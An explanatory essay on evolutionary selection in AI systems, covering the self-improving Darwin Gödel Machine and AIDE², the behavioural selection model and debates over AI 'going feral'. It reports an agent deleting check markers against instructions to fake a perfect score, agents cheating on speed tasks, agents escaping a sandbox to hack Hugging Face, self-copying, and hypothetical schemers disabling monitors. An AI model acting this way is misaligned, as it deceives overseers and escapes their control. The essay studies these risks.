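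They also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, which revealed serious security failures, contributed to the company's bankruptcy. However, plane crashes are widely reported, and they endanger the passengers who chose the airline. An AI developer may lose few customers if its system gives slightly bad advice to millions of people or harms someone who never chose to use it.

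Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that engineers understand AI systems less well than aircraft, but reply that breeders produced tame animals and edible crops long before they knew about genes. They also mention that new varieties of potato often turned out to be poisonous. The comparison is therefore only partly reassuring, because breeders can select against a trait only after they discover it.

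### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction between two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria of selection and control copying. Developers already work this way when they generate many variants of a prompt or model and keep those that score best on a test. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. Tierra, with its parasites, is a small example. Müller and colleagues warn that even very simple systems reliably evolve cheating and manipulation in an ecosystem scenario, and that AI development is moving towards one.

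They also see a danger in the breeder scenario. A farmer who selects cows for milk or sheep for wool doesn't make them better at escaping. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because of their greater cognitive ability. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the argument that selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

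In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to the April paper, Boudry argues that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence by itself makes a system more likely to try to escape. It applies less to agents that can spend money, write software and operate other computers, because a chess program can only choose moves. An agent can also cause trouble without wanting freedom. A more capable one can find more ways to complete its task, including some that its owner would have forbidden if anyone had thought of them.

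### When breeder and buyer want different things

In practice, a dog breeder wants sales, the buyer may want a fierce guard dog, and the neighbours don't want either of them to have one. The simplest version of the dog analogy leaves out this conflict by assuming that one person chooses the dogs and lives with the result. AI also has sellers, buyers and other people affected by their choices. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks makes the related point that tamed AI might serve whoever owns the machine instead of humanity.

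Müller and colleagues argue that this makes the word "domesticated" less reassuring. A company may select for docility, but websites then favour the versions that hold people's attention, and criminals favour those that get past filters. Boudry replies that these selectors are all still people pursuing human aims. When tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, for example, the companies were to blame, not blind evolution. Boudry adds that domestication usually involved many breeders. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a common plan, and dog owners took their breeds in many different directions. On this view, a variety of selectors should make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish.

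If most of the people choosing between AI systems share a weakness, such as a liking for flattery, their separate choices will push in the same direction. Suppose a developer offers two versions of an assistant, one candid and one flattering, to equal numbers of new subscribers. Each month, 85% of the candid version's subscribers stay, compared with 90% of the flattering version's. After a year, the flattering version has about twice as many subscribers left. A developer who assigned computing by demand would then run about twice as many copies of it, even if nobody at the company wanted the flattering version to win and most subscribers, when asked, said they preferred candour. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a similar process in farming, in which people change a breed by keeping their favourite animals, without planning to change it.

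Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, the company released a version of GPT-4o that its safety team had flagged as excessively sycophantic, but that test users had come back to more often. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after users complained publicly about the flattery. Boudry could cite the withdrawal as domestication at work, although OpenAI, as the breeder, had to remove a trait that its own measure of success had favoured. People noticed this trait because it was blatant.

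### Can people keep control of copying?

Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves for many generations with no human supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". The two sides disagree about how close it is and how bad it would be.

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control over copying selects for the ability to escape it. Suppose that a million ordinary self-copying programs and one evasive program are spreading on the internet, and that both kinds multiply 20-fold between clean-ups. If each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary programs but only 90% of the evasive ones, each round multiplies the ordinary programs by 0.2 and the evasive ones by 2. After six rounds there are, on average, 64 of each, and it looks as if the clean-up has nearly succeeded. After ten rounds the ordinary programs are almost certainly gone, and there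 are about 1,000 evasive ones. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way, and Ofria's attempt to delete fast copiers in Avida failed for a similar reason.

In a letter to PNAS in July 2026, Boudry called current AI "domesticated, not feral" and argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how near the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and installed copies there. They grant that these abilities did not evolve, but say that the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible.

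They also argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, which may not reveal rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of missing the problem. At a million uses a day, the system would fail about ten times daily. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged only by appearance and behaviour. That is true, but a single dog can do only limited damage, and breeders never released large numbers of identical dogs at once.

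Boudry expects that even if some AI systems did go feral, the result would be a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and decades of computer viruses have not brought down the internet. Computer viruses are weak evidence, though, because people write them. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, in Godfrey-Smith's sense, because they have no source of variation. A program that could adapt without a programmer's help might be much harder to contain.

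The two sides are closer on policy. Müller and colleagues want copying to remain under complete, centralised human control, and Boudry too would ban the release of self-replicating agents. But they disagree about the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Müller and colleagues invoke it, while Boudry thinks it has itself done harm, for example by discouraging nuclear power and so prolonging the use of fossil fuels.

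A system that copies itself once in an experiment is still a long way from evolving. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five things:

1. The system can start new copies of itself.
2. Something persists from copy to copy, such as memories, prompts or code.
3. The system can change what persists.
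4. Something favours some versions over others, such as test scores, sales or success in avoiding detection.
5. The system has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented servers.

Many agents already have several of these. Rana and Singh propose that developers record the descent of prompts, memories and adapters, and forbid agents to obtain computing power on their own. The ban matters because the main obstacle to a feral lineage is that somebody has to pay for its computing. A lineage could earn the money or steal the computing power. One commenter on Boudry's essay points to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lineage without customers could get computing time through such a break-in, though breaking in does not by itself produce descendants.

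### Selection inside a model

Boudry writes that deception in biology requires something that benefits from it. A moth whose wings look like a predator's eyes doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but the genes for the pattern spread because the deception works. Boudry argues that a language model already released to users doesn't benefit in this way, because its spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

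During training, though, a model's actions can affect which parts of it are kept. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to analyse this. Its units are "cognitive patterns", the tendencies inside an AI model that drive its actions. Training strengthens the patterns behind actions that score well and weakens the rest. A pattern succeeds if it still drives the AI model's behaviour once people are using that model. To predict which patterns will succeed, they ask which ones lead to actions in training that cause those same patterns to be kept.

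Suppose that developers train a model to write programs and score each program by running tests on it. The model can get a perfect score by writing a program that contains the tests' expected answers and does nothing else. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could all lead the model to cheat in this way:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at a high score, or at keeping their influence over the model, for its own sake.
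- *Schemers* aim at something else in the long run, and seek influence now because it will help them get it.
- *Kludges* are collections of habits that happened to score well in training, such as copying expected answers or flattering the user.

Since these all produce the same behaviour, they get the same score, and selection can't favour one over another. Which one ends up in control must depend on something else, such as which forms most easily. After training, their effects could differ greatly. A kludge might go on cheating on tests and do nothing worse, much as people with a taste for sugar eat too many sweets, while a schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it.

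The behavioural selection model weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They say that a system would hide its selfishness from its developers only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises. In their view, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing. In the behavioural selection model, however, a scheming pattern has to form only once, because training then preserves it along with anything else that scores well. The model does not show how likely this is. By its own account, the follow-up post also leaves out what may be the largest influence on an AI system's motives, the system's own reflection. According to the post, culture is likely to matter too, once AI systems can remember more and communicate with one another.

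### Personas that people pass on

Anthropic describes a language model as something like an actor or author that can produce a vast range of characters, including the helpful assistant. Such a character can spread from one model to another without anyone copying weights.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) documents a group of such characters, which Lopez calls Spiral Personas. They appeared in long conversations in the spring of 2025, almost always with ChatGPT and probably with GPT-4o. Many users came to see the persona as a friend or romantic partner. Some then posted "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's conversations. Users also moved their personas to other companies' models, often at the persona's suggestion. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the personas started a project with their users in about 30% of cases.

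Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that what reproduces is the underlying meme, meaning the set of ideas and phrases that people pass on, and that the persona is closer to a symptom. On this view, if a developer retired a model, the persona might survive, because the prompts would still exist and other models could respond to them.

The personas clearly spread, but this does not show that they evolve, because the differences between them may not affect how far they spread. Douglas proposed testing this by checking whether the personas still look much alike in late 2026. If they do, selection on them is probably weak. A simpler explanation for the resemblance between personas in different conversations is that users of the same model, with similar interests, could produce similar characters without copying from one another.

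There is firmer evidence that users' attachment can keep a model running. Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that proposals to delete charming AI systems would cause outrage. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Users protested, many saying they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite a campaign to keep it. Users' attachment therefore kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. It did so by changing OpenAI's decision, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, but the model's ability to inspire attachment also made it harder for OpenAI to remove the model when it wanted to.

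### Could people and AI become one reproducing unit?

If people and AI systems come to depend on each other closely enough, selection might act on the two together. This happened to two microbes that merged into the ancestor of animal and plant cells and now reproduce as one. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey raised the possibility of a similar merger in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that Rainey and Michael Hochberg have since argued that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", an idea it calls speculative.

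Rainey distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from changes that also create a new unit of selection. Writing is a plausible example of the first kind, since it transformed human societies without making people and their books a single unit of selection. For AI to bring about the second kind, human-AI pairs would have to produce new pairs that resembled them. For example, a family assistant might learn from the parents and then pass to their children, along with what it had learned. If some assistants helped families raise more children, those assistants would become more common along with the families.

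Today's assistants do not spread this way, because one model serves millions of unrelated families, and any of them can switch to another model next month. Zhang and Li's objection to holobionts applies here, because the assistant and its users do not share the same fate. An assistant that took up so much of its users' time that they had fewer children would reduce their fitness, but it could still spread as long as new subscribers kept paying for it.

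## What steers evolution when systems design their own successors?

People choose which commercial AI systems to copy, but as Harris notes, AI systems do a growing share of the work of designing new ones. A system can examine its own code, look for a weakness and write a change to fix it, so the differences between parent and offspring no longer come from copying errors. Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection exclude changes made with foresight, but foresight is rarely reliable enough to replace testing, so there still has to be some way of selecting which designs to keep.

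### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They started with a coding agent, a language model with software that let it run commands and edit files. The agent and its successors rewrote only that software, which was an ordinary programming task for them, while the model's parameters stayed fixed.

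Each run made 80 new agents, in the following way:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

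No agent ever leaves the archive. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half the tasks starts with about ten times the chance of being chosen as a parent as one that solves a fifth. Once it has nine working children, its chance falls to about that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. The rule therefore favours good agents that have had few children.

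On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from Python projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents gave themselves a tool that replaces one piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. The gains on SWE-bench carried over to a newer language model, with which the best agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the original agent solved 19.0%. The best agent's lineage included two agents that scored worse than their parents, and there were similar setbacks in the Avida population that evolved EQU.

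Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks, on which the original agent solved 14%:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: each working agent replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

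The version without an archive resembles a single system that keeps changing itself. It made little or no progress because each new agent replaced the old one even if it scored worse, so earlier gains could be lost. The comparison somewhat favors the full system, which cost about $22,000 per run on SWE-bench. The version without an archive and the one in which the original agent made every change each cost about $10,000.

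In the full system, the number of offspring an agent has depends largely on its benchmark score. A different test would favour different agents, even if they copied and edited themselves in the same way. In another run, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on avoiding a fault in which the language model sometimes wrote out the result of using a tool without having used it. The agent's software added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran, so a hidden check could detect imitated tool use by looking for those markers in the model's own text. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 without fixing it, by deleting the code that added the markers the check relied on, although it had been instructed not to change them.

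### Keeping a change only if it helps

A single line of descent can improve if something tests each new version before it replaces the old one. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system called AIDE² that works this way. One agent rewrites the code of a second agent, which does AI research tasks such as training a model to reach a target. The system keeps a new version only if it scores higher than the best so far. Every version has the same budget for each task, so none can win by spending more. Each version sees one set of scores while it works, and the system uses a hidden set to decide whether to keep it.

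In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent from the eight-day run also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used for selection, including one on weather forecasting that was unlike any of the selection tasks.

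Some familiar features of evolution reappear. The final agent contains a rule against trusting lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed the rule over later runs, it had never changed which solution the agent chose. The rule seems to be a hitchhiker, kept because other changes in the same rewrite helped. Chance also matters, because if a worse version gets a lucky score, it becomes the new standard and all later rewrites start from it.

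In the eight-day run, the human-designed agent did the rewriting, so the improved agents were not yet improving themselves. To test whether an improved agent would be better at rewriting, Srikanth and colleagues used one for three runs and the human-designed agent for another three. The final scores averaged 0.780 and 0.782 respectively, and the team called the test inconclusive. An agent that is better at research tasks is therefore not necessarily better at designing its successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that the two abilities go together, since 51.3% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change.

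According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent's own test score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so the later Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's potential from the combined performance of all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places this system in the same line of development as the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes.

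### A one-way tree of designs

Harris has built a mathematical model of lineages that design their own successors. In the model, possible programs form a tree that branches without end. Each program has a probability of proposing each of its possible successors, which depends only on its own code. People do not control these probabilities, but they decide how much computing a program's successors get. A program's fitness is that amount divided by the computing it had, so a program with a fitness of 2 passes on twice as much as it had. The tree is one-way, so a lineage never returns to an earlier design. Ordinary mutation is different because a later mutation can reverse an earlier one.

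To predict which lineages will last, Harris defines the *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of computing at a program and let Z be the total that its descendants have after s generations. Then

lineage exponent = limit of Z^(1/s) as s grows

This is the lineage's long-run average growth factor, much like Pence and Ramsey's definition of fitness. Suppose that program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have 1.1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.5. X's lineage is three times as large as Y's after one generation, but Y's overtakes it in the fifth and is about 120 times as large after 20. X's early success doesn't affect its exponent, which is 1.1, compared with 1.5 for Y.

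A program's lineage includes the lineages of all its descendants, so none of them can have a higher exponent than the program. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and its two successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Each later step raises or lowers fitness by half as much as the step before. The weaker successor's descendants can approach a fitness of 1 but never exceed it, while the stronger one's can approach 2. A lineage that takes even one step down can never catch up, and its share of the population shrinks towards zero.

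### Why fitness can fall without limit

Fisher's theorem doesn't rule out falling fitness in self-designing systems, because every generation may consist of entirely new designs. In the model's simplest case, each program has only one possible successor, which is always less fit than its parent, so selection has no variation to act on.

Having many branches doesn't prevent decline if fitness falls along all of them. Suppose every program is equally likely to design a successor with 90% of its own fitness or one with 50%. The fitter successors always get more computing and leave more descendants. But even if people funded only the best design in each generation, fitness would fall by 10% every time. In the Price equation, the transmission term outweighs the selection term.

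The table shows the average fitness in this tree, along with a version in which every program also has a 10% chance of leaving a faithful copy that does nothing but copy itself from then on:

| Generation | No copies | 10% chance of a faithful copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Harris grants that it seems odd for an intelligent system to design successors worse than itself. It might do so on the way to something better, as the winning lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine did twice. It might also misjudge its designs, and nearly half of the new agents in that experiment could no longer edit code.

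### Faithful copying returns as an assumption

The copies in the last column illustrate a condition Harris calls *η-locking*. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of leaving a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only more copies like itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest level that any lineage can reach.

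The proof compares growth rates. Locked copies with a fitness of 1 hold steady, while those with a fitness of 0.9 shrink by 10% a generation, so the fittest make up a growing share of the locked copies. Unlocked programs can't keep up by designing more programs of equal fitness, because a share η of their successors in each generation are locked copies. In the example, the first program's locked copies never have more than a tenth of the original amount of computing, but their share of what remains grows as everything else shrinks.

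The guarantee is much weaker if successors need not be locked. If every program has at least a fixed chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run average growth factor is at least η times the maximum. With a 10% chance, the guaranteed minimum is only a tenth of the maximum, and average fitness may keep rising and falling.

So faithful reproduction still has a role in a theory of systems that need not resemble their parents at all. It preserves the best design so far while other programs try something new. In the model, an old design survives only by copying itself, because the model counts only running programs. In practice, designs can be preserved in other ways. The Darwin Gödel Machine has an archive, AIDE² keeps its best version until a rewrite beats it, and any developer can store a model's file and run it again later. Harris's result is therefore a strong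 case for some kind of memory, but not for reproduction in particular.

Locking can also slow evolution to a halt, as happened when Hintze's models began to copy themselves exactly. Harris shows that when fitness is bounded, locked copies, which design nothing new, eventually take over almost the whole population. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program may be so successful that its offspring outnumber all the old locked copies, even though most of those offspring are failures. Systems with very low fitness can then keep reappearing in large numbers. Even with a limit, unfit programs become rare but don't disappear altogether, which matters if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

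The model leaves out communication between AI systems, any response to what people or other systems are doing, and the mixing of code from different lineages. Designers of self-improving agents already use such mixing. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that combines agents from separate lineages, which the branches of Harris's tree cannot do.

### Rewards for deception

A lineage that reaches maximum fitness is good for people only if they fund the right things. Harris considers a system whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one earned by being capable and the other by deceiving the people who judge it. If the two traits vary independently, fitness is bounded, and η-locking holds, then both parts rise to their maximum, so capability doesn't protect against deception.

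For example, suppose that capable systems have a fitness of 1.2 if they are honest and 1.3 if they are deceptive. Starting from equal numbers, the deceptive ones will outnumber the honest ones by about 55 to 1 after 50 generations. This result depends on deceptive systems having the higher fitness on average. If judges caught a tenth of them in each generation and cut off their computing, their average fitness would fall to 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, and the honest systems would eventually outnumber them. But selection would then favour forms of deception that are harder to catch.

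Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective criteria, such as performance on well-defined computing tasks. This would remove the reward for fooling people. Harris accepts that it would not prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, the agent that deleted the markers got a perfect score from a fully automatic check. Anyone who relied on that score would have been as wrong as someone the agent had persuaded.

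AIDE² provides some more encouraging evidence. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to write faster code for graphics chips, then checked whether speedups in an isolated test carried over to real use. By the team's measure, the starting agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases, the human-designed agent in 39% and the final agent in 32%. The system had not used these tasks at all, so it had not selected for honesty on them. But the final agent and the human-designed one differ by only about three cases, and the researchers don't know which rewrites caused the improvement. The hidden scores may have helped by favouring agents whose solutions worked outside the tests they could see.

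The final agent also added code that fixed a fault in one task's evaluation. Previously, if a solution failed one test case, the scoring program crashed and failed it on all the others. The repair was useful, but it probably also raised the agent's own score, so it is weak evidence about whether selection favours honest agents. It shows that the agent's code could affect its own evaluation, and the same kind of access could let another agent do what the marker-deleting agent did.

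### Selection, learning and search

A self-designing system can change much faster than one that relies on natural selection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimate how much faster, using a simple model of evolution in an uncertain environment. In each generation, every individual chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds. Individuals that choose it all have the same number of offspring, and the rest have none. All individuals face the same conditions, so a lineage that always makes the same choice will die out the first time that choice fails. The best strategy is to match the odds, so if one action succeeds 80% of the time, 80% of the lineage should choose it.

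Lo and Zhao call the cost of doing anything else *growth regret*. If the better action succeeds with probability p and a share f of the lineage chooses it, then

growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For an action that succeeds 80% of the time but that individuals choose only 50% of the time, this is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19 in log growth per generation. Suppose a successful individual leaves two offspring. The lineage that splits evenly stays the same size, because half of it doubles and the other half dies. The lineage that matches the odds multiplies by 1.6 when the action succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails, for a long-run average of 1.21 per generation. After ten generations, it would typically be about seven times as large as the other lineage. In information theory, the same formula measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

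Lo and Zhao then imagine that the odds change for good. A few individuals already behave in the best way for the new conditions, and the rest still follow the old odds. The population can adapt in three ways:

- In *Darwinian* evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the well-adapted lineage takes over.
- In *Lamarckian* evolution, members of the other lineage also learn, and their offspring inherit the result. Each generation closes a fixed share of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour.
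- In *agent-directed* evolution, members of that lineage also try out several variants of their behaviour before they learn. An evaluator picks the best one, and the agent decides how many to try.

In the main example, the probability that one action succeeds rises from 40% to 60%, and one individual in 10,000 is already adapted. Learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and a variant can close up to half of it. Darwinian evolution takes an average of 145 generations to reduce growth regret to 1% of its starting value, Lamarckian evolution takes 22, and agent-directed evolution takes 6.2 with one variant and 3.9 with ten. Most of the 145 generations pass while the rare adapted lineage becomes common. Darwinian evolution would never succeed if no individual were adapted at the start, because the model has no mutation.

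The order depends on how effective learning is. Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution in the long run when learning closes more than a fraction 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour under the new odds. In the example, Δ is 0.081, so the threshold is 7.8%. When learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than Darwinian evolution.

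Agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian evolution in this model, partly because the model assumes that it adds search to the same learning and that every variant moves behaviour in the right direction. Real designers are less reliable. In AIDE², only seven of 99 rewrites beat the best earlier version. Search also takes computing time, which the comparison in generations leaves out. When Lo and Zhao include it, an agent minimising computation should try fewer variants on hard problems, where each attempt achieves less, while an agent maximising only speed should try as many as it can. Their example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and which about 10,000 AI agents solved in 88 hours.

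### When the evaluator is wrong

The agents working on Navier–Stokes had an unusually good evaluator, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Most tests measure only part of what people want. Lo and Zhao therefore change the model so that the evaluator and the learning that follows both favour the wrong behaviour. The lineage approaches this wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Progress looks excellent throughout by the evaluator's measure, but the true growth regret settles at a fixed level.

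The population can still recover if some members are already well adapted and don't follow the evaluator. They leave more offspring in the real environment, so they gradually replace the misguided lineage through natural selection. But the closer the wrong target is to the right one, the smaller their advantage and the longer this takes. Suppose the best choice is to take an action 60% of the time and the evaluator favours 50%. The growth regret is then about 0.02 per generation, and if the well-adapted lineage starts as one individual in 10,000, it would need roughly 450 generations to reach half of the population. If the evaluator favours 55%, it would need about 1,800. The misguided lineage gets close to its target within about ten generations.

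A small error in a test can therefore last much longer than a large one. It may also do less harm in each generation, but harm that the test doesn't measure could still be large even if the system's growth hardly suffers. Recovery also requires rivals that escaped the mistake, and there might be none if every developer selected systems with the same faulty benchmark.

### Two drivers

When systems design their own successors, what lasts depends on both the evaluator inside the design process, which selects the changes to keep, and survival outside it, which for AI systems usually means that somebody keeps paying for them. Both can increase the number of copies, but neither requires counting offspring. A system could pass every internal test and still disappear because nobody wanted it, or it could attract plenty of money and never get to design a successor.

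The inner driver is usually much faster than outside selection. AIDE² evaluated its 99 rewrites in eight days, so the hidden tests had shaped the system before any customer could choose between versions. Outside selection can still expose faults that the evaluator misses, because a system that fails in real use may lose its funding however well it scores on tests.

However, survival outside doesn't always steer a system towards what people want. In Lo and Zhao's model, the right behaviour is whichever one makes a lineage grow fastest. If customers keep paying for flattery or an addictive product, survival outside can undo a careful evaluator's work inside. Whether internal evaluation and outside survival support or oppose each other depends on who sets the tests and who pays.

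The evaluator can also change as the systems it judges become more capable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents were outside the agents' own code, but Zhang and colleagues suggest letting later versions rewrite them. An agent that could rewrite these rules would help decide what counts as an improvement, and it might choose successors that share its current goals over others that would score higher.

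## Would selection still rule minds that can choose their own goals?

People can't delete their wish for children or status, but a mind that ran as a program might be able to, and might pass that change on to all its copies. Much of the debate about such minds concerns *uploads*, people whose brains have been scanned in enough detail to run as software. No one has made a human upload, so the debate relies on reasoning about selection rather than experiments.

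### Would biological motives fade?

The astronomer Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, expects uploads to lose the drives that selection gave their ancestors. Most of his opponents believe that people want children and settle new land because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. If so, he argues, selection would no longer maintain these drives once minds stopped passing on genes. Yet futurists who explain human nature this way usually expect uploads to keep expanding, and to do so faster.

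Ćirković's example is *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which uploaded citizens can easily copy themselves and send the copies across the galaxy. They have no genes to pass on and no relatives to favour. Ćirković predicts that a civilisation of such minds would stay compact, because signals take longer to cross a larger computer, and would try to use its resources better instead of gathering more. He suggests replacing reproduction with a principle from the historian Steven Dick, who thinks that cultures evolve mainly by preserving and improving knowledge and intelligence. Astronomers have seen no galaxy that an expanding civilisation has rebuilt. This fits the prediction, but it would also fit if technological civilisations were extremely rare, and Ćirković accepts that the observation alone can't show which explanation is right.

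The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Biting Evolution Bullets* that selection needs neither DNA nor violence. Anything that minds pass on to their copies can function as a gene, including how much they like making copies. If some of Egan's citizens make ten copies each and others make none, those who copy themselves will become more common, even if everyone has plenty and nobody fights. Hanson adds that he knows of no calculation in which selection leads to a compact civilisation.

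*Transcend Or Die*, a follow-up by another writer on the same blog, quantifies the reply. If 99% of a population gives up expansion and the other 1% keeps doubling, the expansionists will equal the whole original population in number after 6.64 doublings, because 2^6.64 is about 100. Anyone who wanted to end expansion would therefore have to persuade or kill every expansionist. This is a good answer to an argument about what most minds would want, but it assumes that the expansionists have room to double and that their copies stay expansionist.

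### An economy of copied minds

In *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST*, Hanson (1994) argued that cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. He expected most uploads to value life even when it was short or hard, and wages to fall even as total wealth rose. He later told Gizmodo that if people can make uploads quickly, the wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware that runs an upload, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good uploads to compete for the job.

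Take a job that pays $50 an hour. Running a mind costs $2 an hour, training one for the job costs $200,000, and each copy works for 10,000 hours. Leaving out the extra payment, the lowest wage that covers the costs is:

| Copies of the trained mind | Training cost per hour of work | Lowest wage that covers costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $22.00 |
| 100 | $0.20 | $2.20 |
| 10,000 | $0.002 | about $2.00 |

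At a wage of $50 an hour, each extra copy earns $48 an hour more than it costs to run, so its owner makes more copies. Rivals do the same, and the wage falls until copying no longer pays. If every doubling of the number of workers halves the wage, it falls from $50 to $2.20 in between four and five doublings. A human who needs $10 an hour for food and rent could not afford to do the job at that wage.

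Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, expects wages to rise at first, while machines do only a few jobs and make people more productive at the rest, and to fall later, when machines can do most jobs. The fall also depends on scarcity. In Epoch AI's version of the argument, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which concerns AI systems that can replace human labour in general, each extra worker adds less because some essential input can't grow as fast as the number of workers. If land, energy and materials all grew as fast as the number of minds, wages could stay high. Even if they didn't, the few remaining humans might live well above subsistence, according to Econlib's restatement of Hanson's view, presumably on income from property.

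Low wages also select among minds. A mind that rests for one hour in every ten has to pay for ten hours of hardware with nine hours of work, which raises the hardware cost per working hour from $2 to $2.22. Employers would rather copy a mind that didn't rest. Hanson, quoted in *The next step in evolution?* (2010), imagines investors who copy a few dozen suitable people trillions of times and then choose among trillions of small adjustments to them. The resulting minds would accept long hours, low pay and death, and would have little interest in children. In this breeder scenario, investors would do the copying and select for profit, so the most copied minds might have no wish to reproduce.

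### What competition could remove

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways in which such competition could destroy what people value. In one, uploads save money by buying skills instead of keeping them. They hire an arithmetic module to do their accounts, a language module to put their thoughts into words and eventually an executive module to run their lives. Those who insist on doing everything themselves lose ground to cheaper rivals. The result could be a rich and intelligent society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but spend all their time on dull work, because humour, love and art no longer help anyone to compete. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and says there is no strong reason to think that evolution leads to them or that it doesn't.

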